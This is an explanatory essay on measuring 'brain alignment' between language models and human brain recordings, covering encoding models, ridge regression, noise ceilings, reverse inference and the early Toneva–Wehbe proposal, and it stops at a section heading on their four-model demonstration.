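# Using the Human Brain as a Reference for Interpreting Language Models

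## How a language model is compared with a brain

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it can translate, summarise and answer questions. To turn its input into a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and for the most part nobody can say what those numbers stand for.

Some researchers give the same text to a language model and a group of people, record the people's brain activity, and test how well they can predict the recordings from the model's internal numbers. The accuracy of these predictions on recordings not used to fit them is the model's *brain alignment*, a term unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. Neuroscientists had already used this kind of comparison to study the brain. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*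 (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) instead used it to study the models, on the grounds that the brain is the only system we have that does understand language. Researchers still disagree about what a good match reveals, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how they measure it.

### Layers, representations and probing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from other tokens in the passage, and produces a new list for every token. The list that a layer computes for a word or passage is the *representation* of that word or passage at that layer.

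These lists are long. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used models ranging from 12 layers of 768 numbers each to 96 layers of 12,288. The largest produces more than a million numbers for every token of text.

No engineer chose those numbers. Developers decide how many layers a model has and what it should predict, and an automatic procedure then gradually adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions improve. What the seventh layer computes is a by-product of that process. Most earlier approaches to language processing used explicit rules of language, as Toneva and Wehbe point out, but neural networks typically do not, so there is no ready description of what each number represents. The 412th number in layer 7 might go up for plural nouns, gloomy passages, or something that has no name in English.

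Researchers usually find out what information a layer's representations contain by *probing*. They collect the layer's representations for many words labelled with a property such as part of speech, train a small classifier to predict the label from the representation alone, and test it on new words. If it does much better than chance, the representation contains information about part of speech. A probe can't show that the model uses this information. Probing also requires someone to choose the property in advance and label examples of it, which is easy for nouns and verbs but hard for the main point of a paragraph. Toneva and Wehbe said they tried another approach because high-level meaning is difficult to capture in a labelling task or in measurements of people's behaviour.

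### What the recordings contain

Most studies in this field use one or more of three recording methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons become active. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, or *voxels*, and produces one value per voxel per image. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (Gao, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), the scanner took an image every two seconds, with voxels of about 2 by 2 by 4 millimetres.

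fMRI locates brain activity precisely but tracks it very slowly, partly because the images are two seconds apart but mostly because the blood signal itself is slow. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that the signal takes 3 to 4 seconds to peak after a burst of neural activity and another 4 to 6 to fall back. Toneva and Wehbe put the peak later, about 6 seconds after a word appears. Speech runs at three or four tokens a second, so any one image mixes the responses to twenty tokens or more.

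Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field that the brain's electrical activity produces. It can take a thousand readings a second, fast enough to follow the response to a single word. MEG is weaker at locating activity, because the sensors sit outside the skull and researchers have to infer where a signal came from. Toneva and Wehbe put its spatial resolution at several centimetres, while Abdou (2022), in *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*, puts it at millimetres.

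Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that touch the surface of the brain, and it is fine-grained in both place and time. But it requires surgery, so the recordings come only from the few patients who have the electrodes for medical reasons. One widely used ECoG dataset covers five people reading 52 sentences. fMRI is the most widely used method. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023), a survey of fMRI and MEG work, lists ten public datasets, of which nine contain fMRI recordings and two contain MEG.

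The most relevant part of the brain for this comparison is the *language network*, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that responds to nearly any kind of language, whether people read it, hear it or sign it. To find it in a particular person, researchers scan that person reading ordinary sentences and then lists of pronounceable nonsense words, and pick out the voxels that respond more to the sentences. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 52 people with six different tasks, from pressing a button to answering questions about what they had read. The test picked out the same voxels whatever the task. The voxels were in somewhat different places in different people, which supports locating the network separately in each person.

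Where that isn't possible, researchers can use the map from *Probabilistic atlas for the language network* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022), which combines scans of more than 800 people to show how likely each spot in the brain is to belong to the network. The choice of area affects the results. Some studies average their scores over the language network, and others over the whole cortex, which includes large regions that have little to do with language.

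### From a page of text to a predicted response

The standard tool is an *encoding model*, a regression that predicts brain recordings from a language model's representations. (A *decoding model* predicts text from brain recordings.) The encoding model is separate from the language model, which stays fixed throughout. The procedure for fMRI is roughly as follows.

People read or listen to a text in the scanner. Toneva and Wehbe used brain recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second, for 45 minutes. Antonello and colleagues had only three people, but each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories.

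The researchers then run the same text through the language model and save the representation of every word at every layer. They must also choose how much preceding text to give the model with each word, since the representation of a word like "bank" depends on what came before it. Antonello and colleagues let the context grow to 512 tokens, then cut it back to 256 and let it grow again.

The next problem is that words go by faster than the scanner takes images. In the Harry Potter recordings, four words go by during each two-second scan, so there are four representations for one brain image. The simplest remedy is to average each entry across the four representations. For example, if the first entry were 0.2, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8 for the four words (invented numbers), the scan would get the value 0.3. Some researchers instead keep only the last word of each scan, reasoning that its representation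 already reflects the words before it. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025), in *LITcoder*, a software library for building encoding models, compared the options on three datasets and found that keeping only the last token gave consistently lower scores than methods that use all of them.

The slow blood response needs a correction too. The image at a given moment mostly reflects words from several seconds earlier, so researchers predict it from several earlier scans' worth of text at once. If xₜ is the averaged representation for scan *t*, the input to the regression is

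zₜ = [xₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₂, xₜ₋₃, xₜ₋₄]

which with two-second scans means copies of the representation delayed by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression can weight each delay differently in each voxel, so nobody has to assume a particular shape for the blood response. The alternative is to assume one. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), the main analysis blends the representations over time according to a textbook response curve, with delayed copies as a check.

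Using four delayed copies quadruples the number of inputs. A model with 768 numbers per layer now supplies 3,072 inputs, and one with 9,216 supplies 36,864. Even with 20 hours of recordings per person, Antonello and colleagues had only about 33,000 images to fit. When inputs outnumber data points, ordinary regression can match the recordings perfectly by fitting the noise, and it will then predict new recordings badly.

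*Ridge regression* is the usual defence. For each voxel it looks for the weights *w* that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖y − Zw‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here *y* is the voxel's recorded activity, with one value per scan. *Z* is a table in which each row holds the stacked representations zₜ for one scan. *w* is a list of weights, one for each column of *Z*, and *Zw* is the predicted activity. The double bars with the small 2 mean "square every entry and add them up", so the first term is the total squared error of the prediction. The second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ (lambda), which is zero or more, sets its strength. When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As λ gets very large, all the weights shrink towards zero and the prediction approaches a constant. In between, the regression gives an input a large weight only if doing so reduces the error enough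 to offset the larger penalty. Researchers choose λ by testing different values within the fitting data, often separately for each voxel.

Researchers use a linear regression because a more flexible method could compute new features of its own from the representations, and a good prediction would then be weaker evidence of what the language model had put there. Abdou describes the linear mapping as a working assumption about how the two systems relate. However, *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared linear regressions with small neural networks on the same task and found that the networks consistently predicted fMRI responses better.

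The test comes on data that the regression has never met. Researchers set aside part of the recording (for preference an unbroken stretch, since neighbouring scans resemble each other), fit the weights on the rest, and predict the part they set aside. They usually rotate, so that every part takes a turn as the test. Then, voxel by voxel, they compute the correlation between predicted and recorded activity:

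r = cov(p, y) / (σₚ σᵧ)

where *p* is the prediction, *y* now stands for the held-out recording, cov is their covariance and each σ is a standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that the prediction is useless.

All of this happens separately for every voxel, layer and person. In the Harry Potter data each reader has between 25,000 and 31,000 voxels in the cortex, so a twelve-layer model calls for something like two and a half to three million regressions. The summary number that comes out at the end, usually an average over voxels for the best layer, is the *brain score*. (Brain-Score, with capitals, is also the name of a public benchmark that ranks models this way.)

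MEG needs fewer steps because its signal is fast enough to separate one word from the next. Toneva and Wehbe therefore skipped the averaging and the delays, and fitted one regression for each sensor at each 25-millisecond slice after a word appeared.

Some studies, including Toneva and Wehbe's, use a matching test instead of reporting correlations. They compare a segment of a real brain recording with two predicted segments, one for the same passage and one for a different passage, and count how often the prediction for the same passage is closer. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted eight different measures across about thirty studies and suspected that matching tests are more lenient than the others.

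### The noise ceiling

Whether a correlation of 0.20 is poor depends on the recording. A voxel responds differently when the same person hears the same story again, because the person's attention wanders, the scanner adds noise, and some brain activity is unrelated to the story. No model of the text can predict this variation. The best score that even a perfect model could reach on a given recording is called the *noise ceiling*. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways of estimating it.

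Antonello and colleagues used this formula:

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + NP / (N × SP))

SP, the signal power, is the amount of variation in the voxel that the story causes. NP, the noise power, is the remaining variation. If the researchers average the recordings before testing, *N* is the number of times the person heard the story.

In an invented example, the noise in a voxel is 5.25 times as strong as the signal, and a person hears the story once. The ceiling is then 1/√6.25, or 0.40. If a language model's predictions reach a raw correlation of 0.20 in that voxel, the normalised score is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 4 percent of the voxel's total variance, and 16 percent was predictable in principle. A normalised score of 0.50 therefore means that the model explains a quarter of the predictable variance, not half.

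If the same person hears the story ten times, averaging the ten recordings cancels much of the noise. The ceiling rises to 0.81 and the same model's raw correlation rises to about 0.40, while the normalised score stays at 0.50. The raw correlation can therefore change even when the model doesn't, which is the main reason for normalising and also a reason not to compare raw correlations from different experiments.

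Nobody knows the true ceiling, so researchers have to estimate it from the recordings, ideally with the same person hearing the same story many times. Antonello and colleagues had one test story that each person heard ten times. In most datasets, each person hears the story only once. Researchers then commonly correlate the response of each person's voxel with the average response of the same voxel in everyone else, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) describes.

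That substitute tends to be too low because people's brains differ. Part of a voxel's response may be repeatable in one person but absent from the group average. An encoding model fitted to that person can predict this part even though the other listeners' responses cannot. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed five common estimators mathematically and found that when responses differ from person to person, estimates of this kind settle below the true ceiling however many people take part. A ceiling that is too low makes the normalised score too high. The researchers suggest that this may be why published scores so often exceed ceilings estimated by extrapolating from small groups of people to an infinite one.

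In such cases, they advise reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalised one. For the invented voxel, that would be 0.20 to 0.50, which is wide, and I think they mean the width to be uncomfortable. Their real recordings came from people looking at pictures and watching an episode of *Sherlock*, so the size of the error for language recordings is still unknown.

With tens of thousands of voxels, some will by chance have a very low estimated ceiling and a high raw score, and dividing the score by the ceiling gives a value above 1. Antonello and colleagues dealt with this by treating any ceiling below 0.25 as 0.25.

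### How small the numbers are

Real scores look a good deal like the invented one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 of them in English. These are the English results for two models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and the larger LLaMA-2-7B from Meta:

| | Raw correlation | Estimated ceiling | Normalised score |
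|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.213 | 0.251 | 0.85 |

LLaMA-2's predictions account for about 4.5 percent of the variation in a typical voxel, as the first column shows. The last column gives its score relative to the ceiling as 0.85, which on its own could suggest that the model has nearly solved the prediction of language responses in the brain. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from the ceiling, which Guo and colleagues estimated from the agreement between listeners. If that estimate is too low, as the analysis by Maier and colleagues suggests, the true score is below 0.85.

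Raw scores also depend on factors unrelated to the language model. Binhuraib and colleagues found lower scores, in all three of their datasets, for people who moved their heads more in the scanner. The quantity of recordings matters even more. Antonello and colleagues found that using ten times as many stories per listener raised the score by 122 percent, while using a language model with ten times as many parameters raised it by about 4 percent. A difference of a few hundredths between two models' scores is therefore meaningful only if the rest of the pipeline was the same.

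The main alternative to fitting a regression is *representational similarity analysis*. Researchers measure how different a model's representations are for every pair of sentences, do the same for the brain responses, and check whether the two tables of differences agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that this method can compare systems whose raw numbers have nothing in common, because it uses only the pattern of similarities and differences within each system.

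### One regression, two uses

A study's results can be laid out as a grid, with a row for each layer of the language model, a column for each brain region, and a score in every cell. Two quite different kinds of research use this grid, and Karamolegkou and colleagues describe both as active.

A neuroscientist uses the model as an instrument for studying the brain. Antonello and colleagues did this with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. They determined whether each voxel's activity corresponded to the model's earlier or later layers, and used the results to map the cortex by the model's stages of processing. Whether the model understands anything hardly matters for this purpose, because it serves as a rich source of features and the map improves as the features do.

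To interpret the model, a researcher uses the same grid with the roles exchanged. If earlier experiments have shown that a region responds to connected sentences but not to isolated words, and layer 7 predicts that region well while layer 1 doesn't, then layer 7 probably holds information about how words combine. This requires no labeled examples, which appeals to people who find probing too narrow. But the inference is only as good as the prior knowledge of the region, and it is open to *reverse inference*, a familiar mistake in brain imaging. A region that handles word combinations may do other things too, and the layer may be matching one of those. Toneva and Wehbe warned about this and said they would interpret a match only where the region's function was well studied or where the same experiment showed that the layer and a specific process predicted overlapping activity.

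## The case for treating the brain as a reference

Toneva and Wehbe gave their reasons for the method before they reported any results. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. High-level meaning, such as what a story is about, is hard to capture in a labelled task or in measurements of people's behaviour.
2. People understand what they read, so their brains must represent that meaning while they read.
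3. Recordings of brain activity can stand in for what the brain represents.
4. If a layer's representations predict a brain region's activity on text that the regression has not seen, the layer and the region share information.
5. Earlier experiments have established what kind of information some regions process.
6. Therefore, a layer that predicts one of those regions probably contains information of that kind.

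The conclusion is only about what information a layer contains. Two systems can hold the same information but arrive at it by different means, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that language models work nothing like brains. Other researchers infer shared computation from good predictions, but that inference needs further premises. There is also a separate dispute about whether human understanding is the right standard for a machine.

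A regression can't keep predicting activity from unrelated numbers, so successful prediction on new text shows that a layer and a region share some information, but not which information. For example, the number of letters in each word would predict some activity in the visual cortex, because longer words take up more of the screen. The method therefore depends heavily on what researchers already know about the region.

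### Separating what a model mixes

Toneva and Wehbe's second reason for using the brain is that it keeps different processes apart. When someone reads a word, the visual signal reaches the visual cortex, at the back of the head, after about 100 milliseconds. Around 50 milliseconds later, a specialised area on the left processes it as a string of letters. The temporal cortex processes the word's meaning between roughly 200 and 500 milliseconds after the word appears. *Aligning context-based statistical models of language with brain activity during reading* (Wehbe, Vaswani and colleagues, 2014) summarised this timeline from earlier MEG experiments.

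A model's representation has no such layout. Word length, part of speech and topic may all affect the same few hundred numbers. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long review of how neuroscience might make AI safer, cites estimates that between 0 and 35 percent of the units in large language models respond to a single identifiable concept, while the rest respond to several.

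Toneva and Wehbe compared brain alignment to a *demultiplexer*, a device that takes one combined signal and separates it into several outputs. The separation happens in the regression weights. For a brain location *s* and a moment *t* after a word appears, the prediction is

ŷ(s, t) = x · w(s, t)

where *x* is the word's representation and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the list of weights fitted for that place and time. The representation stays the same throughout and only the weights change. Each set of weights picks out whatever part of *x* helps to predict activity there and then, so one list of numbers becomes a map of where and when it is useful.

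Toneva and Wehbe tried this on a case where they already knew the answer. ELMo, a language model from 2018, first gives each word a *word embedding*, a representation that ignores the surrounding words. These embeddings very likely contain information about a word's length and part of speech. Toneva and Wehbe used them to predict MEG recordings from three people reading a Harry Potter chapter, with a separate test for each of 102 places on the helmet and 20 moments after each word. The embeddings began to predict activity at the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, and the predictable area then moved forward.

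To find out which information was responsible, they ran the same matching test with the embedding, with a simple label such as word length, and with the two together. They estimated the overlap as

shared = A + B − (A ∪ B)

where *A* is the accuracy with the embedding, *B* the accuracy with the label, and *A* ∪ *B* the accuracy with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the embedding is right 70 percent of the time, word length 62 percent and the combination 72 percent. The shared accuracy is then 60 percent, or 10 points better than guessing. Most of what word length can predict at that place and time, the embedding can predict too.

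The embedding overlapped with word length over the visual cortex from about 100 milliseconds. Between 200 and 250 milliseconds, it overlapped mostly with part of speech, towards the front and top of the helmet. Other experiments had found a response at about that time and place when a sentence contained a word of the wrong part of speech. So the method recovered two known properties and separated them in the expected order. Toneva and Wehbe called this a proof of concept, which seems right, because it revealed nothing new about ELMo. The overlap formula is also approximate. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so two unrelated sources of information may raise it by less together than the sum of their separate gains, and the formula would count the shortfall as overlap.

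The brain also limits what this kind of separation can achieve. If one region handles two kinds of information at the same moment, the method can't separate them. It misses anything in the model that has no counterpart in the recordings.

### Why the expectations came from experiments

To interpret a match between a language model and a brain region, researchers need to already have some idea of what the region does. Toneva and Wehbe relied on experimental results for this, preferring experiments with natural material such as stories. They did not rely on a theory of how the brain processes language because there are several competing theories and no agreement on which is correct. An interpretation built on one of them would fail if that theory turned out to be wrong.

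Toneva and Wehbe divided the brain's language areas into two groups, based mainly on a 2011 experiment by Lerner and colleagues in which people heard a story in forms ranging from disconnected words to whole paragraphs. Group 1, which contains the inferior frontal gyrus and the middle and upper parts of the temporal lobe, responded consistently from person to person even when the words were disconnected. Group 2, which contains areas further back and higher up, including the angular gyrus and the precuneus, responded consistently only to longer fragments like sentences and paragraphs. Toneva and Wehbe interpreted group 1 as processing both single words and combinations of words, and group 2 as processing only longer stretches. On this view, a model layer that predicts activity in group 2 contains information about how words combine.

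Such an expectation can still hold if any particular theory is rejected, but it is coarse, since it distinguishes only short-range from long-range information. It also requires some interpretation. People probably pay closer attention to a story than to a list of unrelated words, so a region whose activity varies with attention could end up in group 2 without combining any words.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that researchers know much less about where the brain processes language, and in what stages, than they do for vision. That leaves fewer regions for which the fifth premise holds.

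The language areas also may not be the right place to look for high-level meaning. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) proposes that the core language system supports only a shallow kind of understanding. On this account, deep understanding requires the language system to pass information to other parts of the brain, which build models of the people, objects and places described and hold memories and knowledge of the world. If that is correct, a layer could predict activity in the language network very well but contain little of what a reader takes away from a story. Group 2 partly avoids this problem because it includes regions, such as the precuneus, that lie outside the language network as defined by the test with nonsense words. But the functions of such regions are even harder to determine.

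### Reverse inference and the safeguards against it

Toneva and Wehbe explained the danger of reverse inference with an example. A researcher scans people while they count objects on a screen and finds that a region is active. Another experiment has shown that the same region is active when people talk silently to themselves. The region may also be active during many other things, so the researcher can't conclude that people count by talking to themselves.

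Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

P(speech | active) = P(active | speech) × P(speech) / P(active)

As a hypothetical example, suppose internal speech occurs in 20 percent of tasks, and the region is active in 80 percent of those tasks and 30 percent of the others. The region is then active in 40 percent of all tasks (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), and the probability of internal speech given activity is 0.16/0.40, or 40 percent, so a conclusion that internal speech occurred is more likely wrong than right. If the region were active in only 2 percent of the other tasks, the probability would be about 91 percent. The inference therefore depends on how selective the region is, and we can't learn that from an experiment that shows only that internal speech activates it.

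The same mistake can happen when a layer predicts activity in a brain region that does several things, so Toneva and Wehbe said they would interpret a match only if one of two conditions held.

One condition for using a brain region as a reference was that researchers had studied its function well, in a task similar to reading a story. The examples were the primary visual cortex, which processes the letters on the screen, and group 2, which is linked to long-range context. The visual cortex is a much safer example because the evidence for group 2 comes largely from one experiment.

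The alternative was to show in the same experiment that the layer and a specific process predict overlapping brain activity, as the researchers did for word length and part of speech. This relies less on earlier work because they measure the connection themselves.

A later case shows why knowledge of the region matters. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) describes how language models trained only on written text predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Words with more letters tend to have more sounds, and when Toneva's group disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity there. Toneva writes that they caught this only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood, and that similar correlations could easily mislead researchers in less familiar areas.

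Toneva and Wehbe also chose not to rank different networks by how well they predict the brain. Two networks may contain the same information about a plot but arrange it differently, making it easier for a linear regression to extract from the first network than from the second. The first network would then score higher despite containing no more information. Toneva and Wehbe therefore compared each network only with itself, changing one factor at a time, such as the layer, the length of the preceding text or the way the network combines information from different words. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because layers of the same network can also arrange information differently, but it leaves far fewer possible explanations for a difference in score.

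Many later researchers did rank networks. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues that compared 43 models on three datasets. A ranking like this may be useful to a neuroscientist looking for the best predictor of brain activity. It is much weaker evidence for someone trying to interpret a model, for the reason Toneva and Wehbe gave.

### Where the proposal came from

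In 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues used statistics about which words occur together in text to predict people's brain responses to 60 nouns. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) credits them with the first demonstration of this kind. They were studying the brain, but two 2014 papers that Mitchell co-wrote also used brain recordings to learn about models of language or improve them.

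The first was by Wehbe and colleagues, who described the brain as "another computational system that processes language" and proposed comparing the two systems to understand both. They trained small neural networks on 67.5 million words of Harry Potter fan fiction and used MEG to record the brain activity of three people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. For each word, the networks computed a summary of the preceding context, an embedding of the word, and the probability of the word given that context. Wehbe and colleagues expected these to correspond, in the reader's brain, to the memory of the story so far, the meaning of the word, and the effort of fitting the word into the story.

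The results broadly followed this pattern. The context summary predicted brain activity increasingly well until the next word appeared, then less well as the reader's own context changed. The embedding was most useful 300 to 400 milliseconds after the word appeared, and the probability was most useful later. The researchers compared only words of equal length when testing whether predictions matched the right words, which reduced the influence of how the words looked. They acknowledged that they hadn't controlled the properties of the text as a conventional experiment would, so they couldn't make firm causal claims.

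They also reported an accidental finding that supports their case rather better than the main results do. The context summary from one network predicted brain activity best a word too early. They checked their code and found that it was returning a delayed value. Nobody could have found this mistake by looking at the numbers, but comparing them with the brain recordings revealed it because the researchers had a definite expectation about timing.

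Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, used recordings to build better word representations. Their reasoning was close to the second premise: when a person reads a word, its meaning necessarily becomes active in the mind, and therefore in the brain. They looked for word vectors *A* that made this quantity as small as possible:

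Σ ‖Xᵢ − AᵢD⁽ᶜ⁾‖² + Σ ‖Yᵢ − AᵢD⁽ᵇ⁾‖² + λ‖A‖₁

*Xᵢ* holds statistics about how noun *i* is used in a large collection of text, and *Yᵢ* holds one person's brain response to it. *D*⁽ᶜ⁾ and *D*⁽ᵇ⁾ are tables that translate the noun's vector *Aᵢ* back into text statistics and brain activity. The last term pushes most vector entries to zero, which makes the vectors easier to interpret. The first sum covers about 17,000 nouns, but the second covers only the 60 that had brain recordings. Those 60 vectors have to fit both kinds of data, and they influence the others through the shared tables.

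To test the vectors, Fyshe and colleagues asked online workers 218 questions about each of the 60 nouns, such as whether it is alive and whether it can bend. Distances between the vectors matched distances between the answers better when the vectors included brain data than when they came from text alone. The vectors that included brain data could also be predicted more accurately from other people's brain activity, even with a different recording method. The researchers had included 11 features to absorb effects such as word length, but the people in the scanner saw a line drawing with each noun, so some of the additional information may have come from the drawing.

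Fyshe and colleagues used behaviour to confirm that brain data had improved the vectors. This is in slight tension with the later argument of Toneva and Wehbe, who turned to the brain partly because behaviour captures high-level meaning poorly. The two are compatible if behaviour reflects simple facts about nouns well but not the meaning of a story. In that case, the early evidence concerns the easier kind of meaning.

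Søgaard (2016), in *Evaluating word embeddings with fMRI and eye-tracking*, made the strongest claim for the brain as a standard. Søgaard wanted a way to compare sets of word embeddings without reference to a particular task, and argued that a valid test must measure meaning and be difficult to "hack". Developers can build embeddings directly from counts of which words occur together, or from dictionaries and networks of related words, so tests based on these sources fail. That left brain recordings and eye movements, measured while people process words. Søgaard conceded that these measurements are noisy, but argued that people understand the words they read, so their understanding must contribute something to the signal.

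The first results were poor. Søgaard picked nine words and checked whether each word had the same nearest neighbour in the embeddings as in the fMRI data. Two of the nine matched with each of the two sets of embeddings. With 50 words, agreement fell to 4 percent for one set and 3.3 percent for the other. The fMRI and eye-tracking data hardly agreed with each other either, matching on zero, two and two words out of 50 in three attempts. If both measure word meaning, they should agree more often.

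Søgaard concluded that comparing distances directly was too noisy, and instead trained a small neural network to predict the recordings from the embeddings. This separated the two sets, and the set with 30 numbers per word fitted the recordings better than the set with 50. But the network was trained on only 100 words and tested on another 100.

Søgaard's idea that brain data can't be hacked held only while nobody was training embeddings on brain recordings at any scale. Fyshe and colleagues had already shown how to do it, and researchers now train language models to predict brain activity. For models trained this way, a good score on similar recordings is no longer an independent check.

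*A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) questioned whether measurements of this kind reflect the meaning of words or simpler properties such as the number of letters and syllables. *CogniVal* (2019) considered brain activity an appropriate basis for judging embeddings. It brought together eye-tracking, EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) and fMRI data in one evaluation framework to cover more of what happens during reading.

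### Later versions of the argument

The abstract of *Bridging Language in Machines with Language in the Brain*, Toneva's doctoral dissertation under Wehbe and Mitchell, gives another reason to compare models directly with people. Some important ideas in AI, such as convolutional networks for processing images, came from invasive experiments on animal brains, though the findings took many years to influence AI. Researchers can't study language this way because no other animal understands complex language. Recordings of human brain activity let them compare models with people without waiting for a full account of how the brain processes language.

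In *The Relationship between Linguistic Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kauf also observes that neuroscientists have no animal in which to study language, but mainly to explain why language models are useful to them. The lack of an animal makes human recordings more valuable for interpreting language models, but it is also one reason researchers know so much less about language regions than about the visual cortex.

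Aw and Toneva (2022), in *Training Language Models to Summarize Narratives Improves Brain Alignment*, used the brain to test whether training had deepened a model's understanding. Researchers had begun training models to summarise long stories in the hope of giving them a deeper understanding of text. But a model might instead learn a shortcut that produces acceptable summaries, and its score on the task wouldn't reveal the difference. Aw and Toneva chose the brain as a reference because they saw it as the one system that "truly understands complex language". They compared four models before and after training on book summaries and found that the training improved brain alignment, which they took as evidence of deeper understanding.

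The comparison changes only one factor within one network, as the rule requires. The paper also tests other explanations, such as better prediction of the next word. But its conclusion goes further than the 2019 argument allows. That argument uses a brain region whose function is known to infer what kind of information a layer contains. Showing understanding also requires assuming that a shortcut wouldn't improve the match with the brain, and a shortcut that keeps track of characters' names might well improve it.

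Toneva's (2022) talk, *Why do large language models align with human brains*, presented a more general way to test such explanations. Researchers measure a model's brain alignment, change one thing about the model or its representations, and measure again. They might remove information about a grammatical property or scramble the order of the input words. If alignment falls, what they removed had contributed to the match. This extends the 2019 safeguards by testing a proposed explanation through intervention, rather than relying only on what the brain region is supposed to do.

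By 2026 Toneva was mostly interested in the opposite direction, using models to understand brains. The essay proposes treating language models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies, which scientists can experiment on but did not design. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist who studies the language network, uses the same comparison in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). Toneva adds that a brain score can't show why a model resembles the brain, and that researchers first need interpretability tools to find out what the model is computing. In 2019 the brain was supposed to help explain the model, but on this later view researchers need to explain much of the model before they can make sense of its match with the brain.

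### What brain alignment adds to probing

Mineault and colleagues make a different case for using neuroscience in interpretability, based more on its methods than on its recordings. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying complicated networks that nobody designed to be understood, and many of their techniques have close equivalents in AI research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, for example, matches the encoding and decoding models of neuroscience with the probes used on artificial networks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a case in which researchers borrowed a method directly. They applied the test that locates the language network in people to 18 language models and found units that respond selectively to language. Disabling those units damaged performance on language tasks far more than disabling random ones.

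Brain alignment is in effect a form of probing. Both methods fit a simple function from a model's representations to a target and test it on new data. In probing the target is a label, such as "noun", and in brain alignment it is the activity of a voxel or sensor.

Using the brain as a reference helps when nobody can write the labels. A reader's brain responds to the mood of a scene without anyone having to define mood. It also responds to things that no researcher has thought to look for, which a probe for a chosen property can't detect.

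But brain alignment is less specific than probing. A successful probe for part of speech shows that a layer contains information about part of speech, whereas a successful prediction of group 2 shows only that the layer contains something relevant to longer passages. To be more specific, researchers need either a brain region whose function is well understood or a measured overlap with a known property, the two conditions that Toneva and Wehbe set themselves. Measuring the overlap requires labels for the property, as probing does, so only the first condition avoids labelling, and few regions meet it. Brain alignment offers the most over probing for kinds of meaning that nobody can label, but its results for those are also the hardest to interpret.

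Failures are also harder to interpret with brain recordings than with probes. If a probe with thousands of clean labels does no better than chance, the layer probably doesn't contain the property in a form that a simple classifier can use. But if a layer fails to predict a brain region, the recording may be too noisy or too slow. The Harry Potter chapter has only 5,176 words and gives about 1,300 brain images per reader. Toneva and Wehbe checked a conclusion from the recordings with labelled grammar tests, which they described as a kind of probe and which had as many as 22,400 items for one type of sentence.

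Like probing, brain alignment can't show that a model uses the information it contains. To show that, researchers have to change the model and see whether its behaviour changes, which is much easier than doing the same with a brain. As Mineault and colleagues point out, AI researchers can read every connection and every unit without noise, and can delete or replace any of them. Many neuroscience techniques exist to cope with noisy, partial recordings, so they are unnecessary here. Mineault and colleagues still expect useful ideas from neuroscience, such as methods for analysing the brain's wiring, though they suggest that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of its insights. They also think that too few people have tried applying AI interpretability methods to the brain.

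Researchers can now also separate a mixed representation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's representations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to Mineault and colleagues, people find these features easier to interpret than the original units, and researchers can strengthen a feature to see what it does. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude kept steering conversations back to the bridge. This method does part of the job that Toneva and Wehbe gave to the demultiplexer, without a scanner, and it directly tests whether a feature affects the model's behaviour. Researchers still need brain recordings to find out whether a person reading the same text represents anything similar.

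## The first demonstration, on four language models

Toneva and Wehbe tried their method on four language models and presented the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2019. Most of their findings agreed with what people already knew or expected about the models. The exception came when they altered one of the models, BERT. This experiment led to the paper's boldest claim, that changing a model to match the brain better can also make it better at language.

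### The readers and the models

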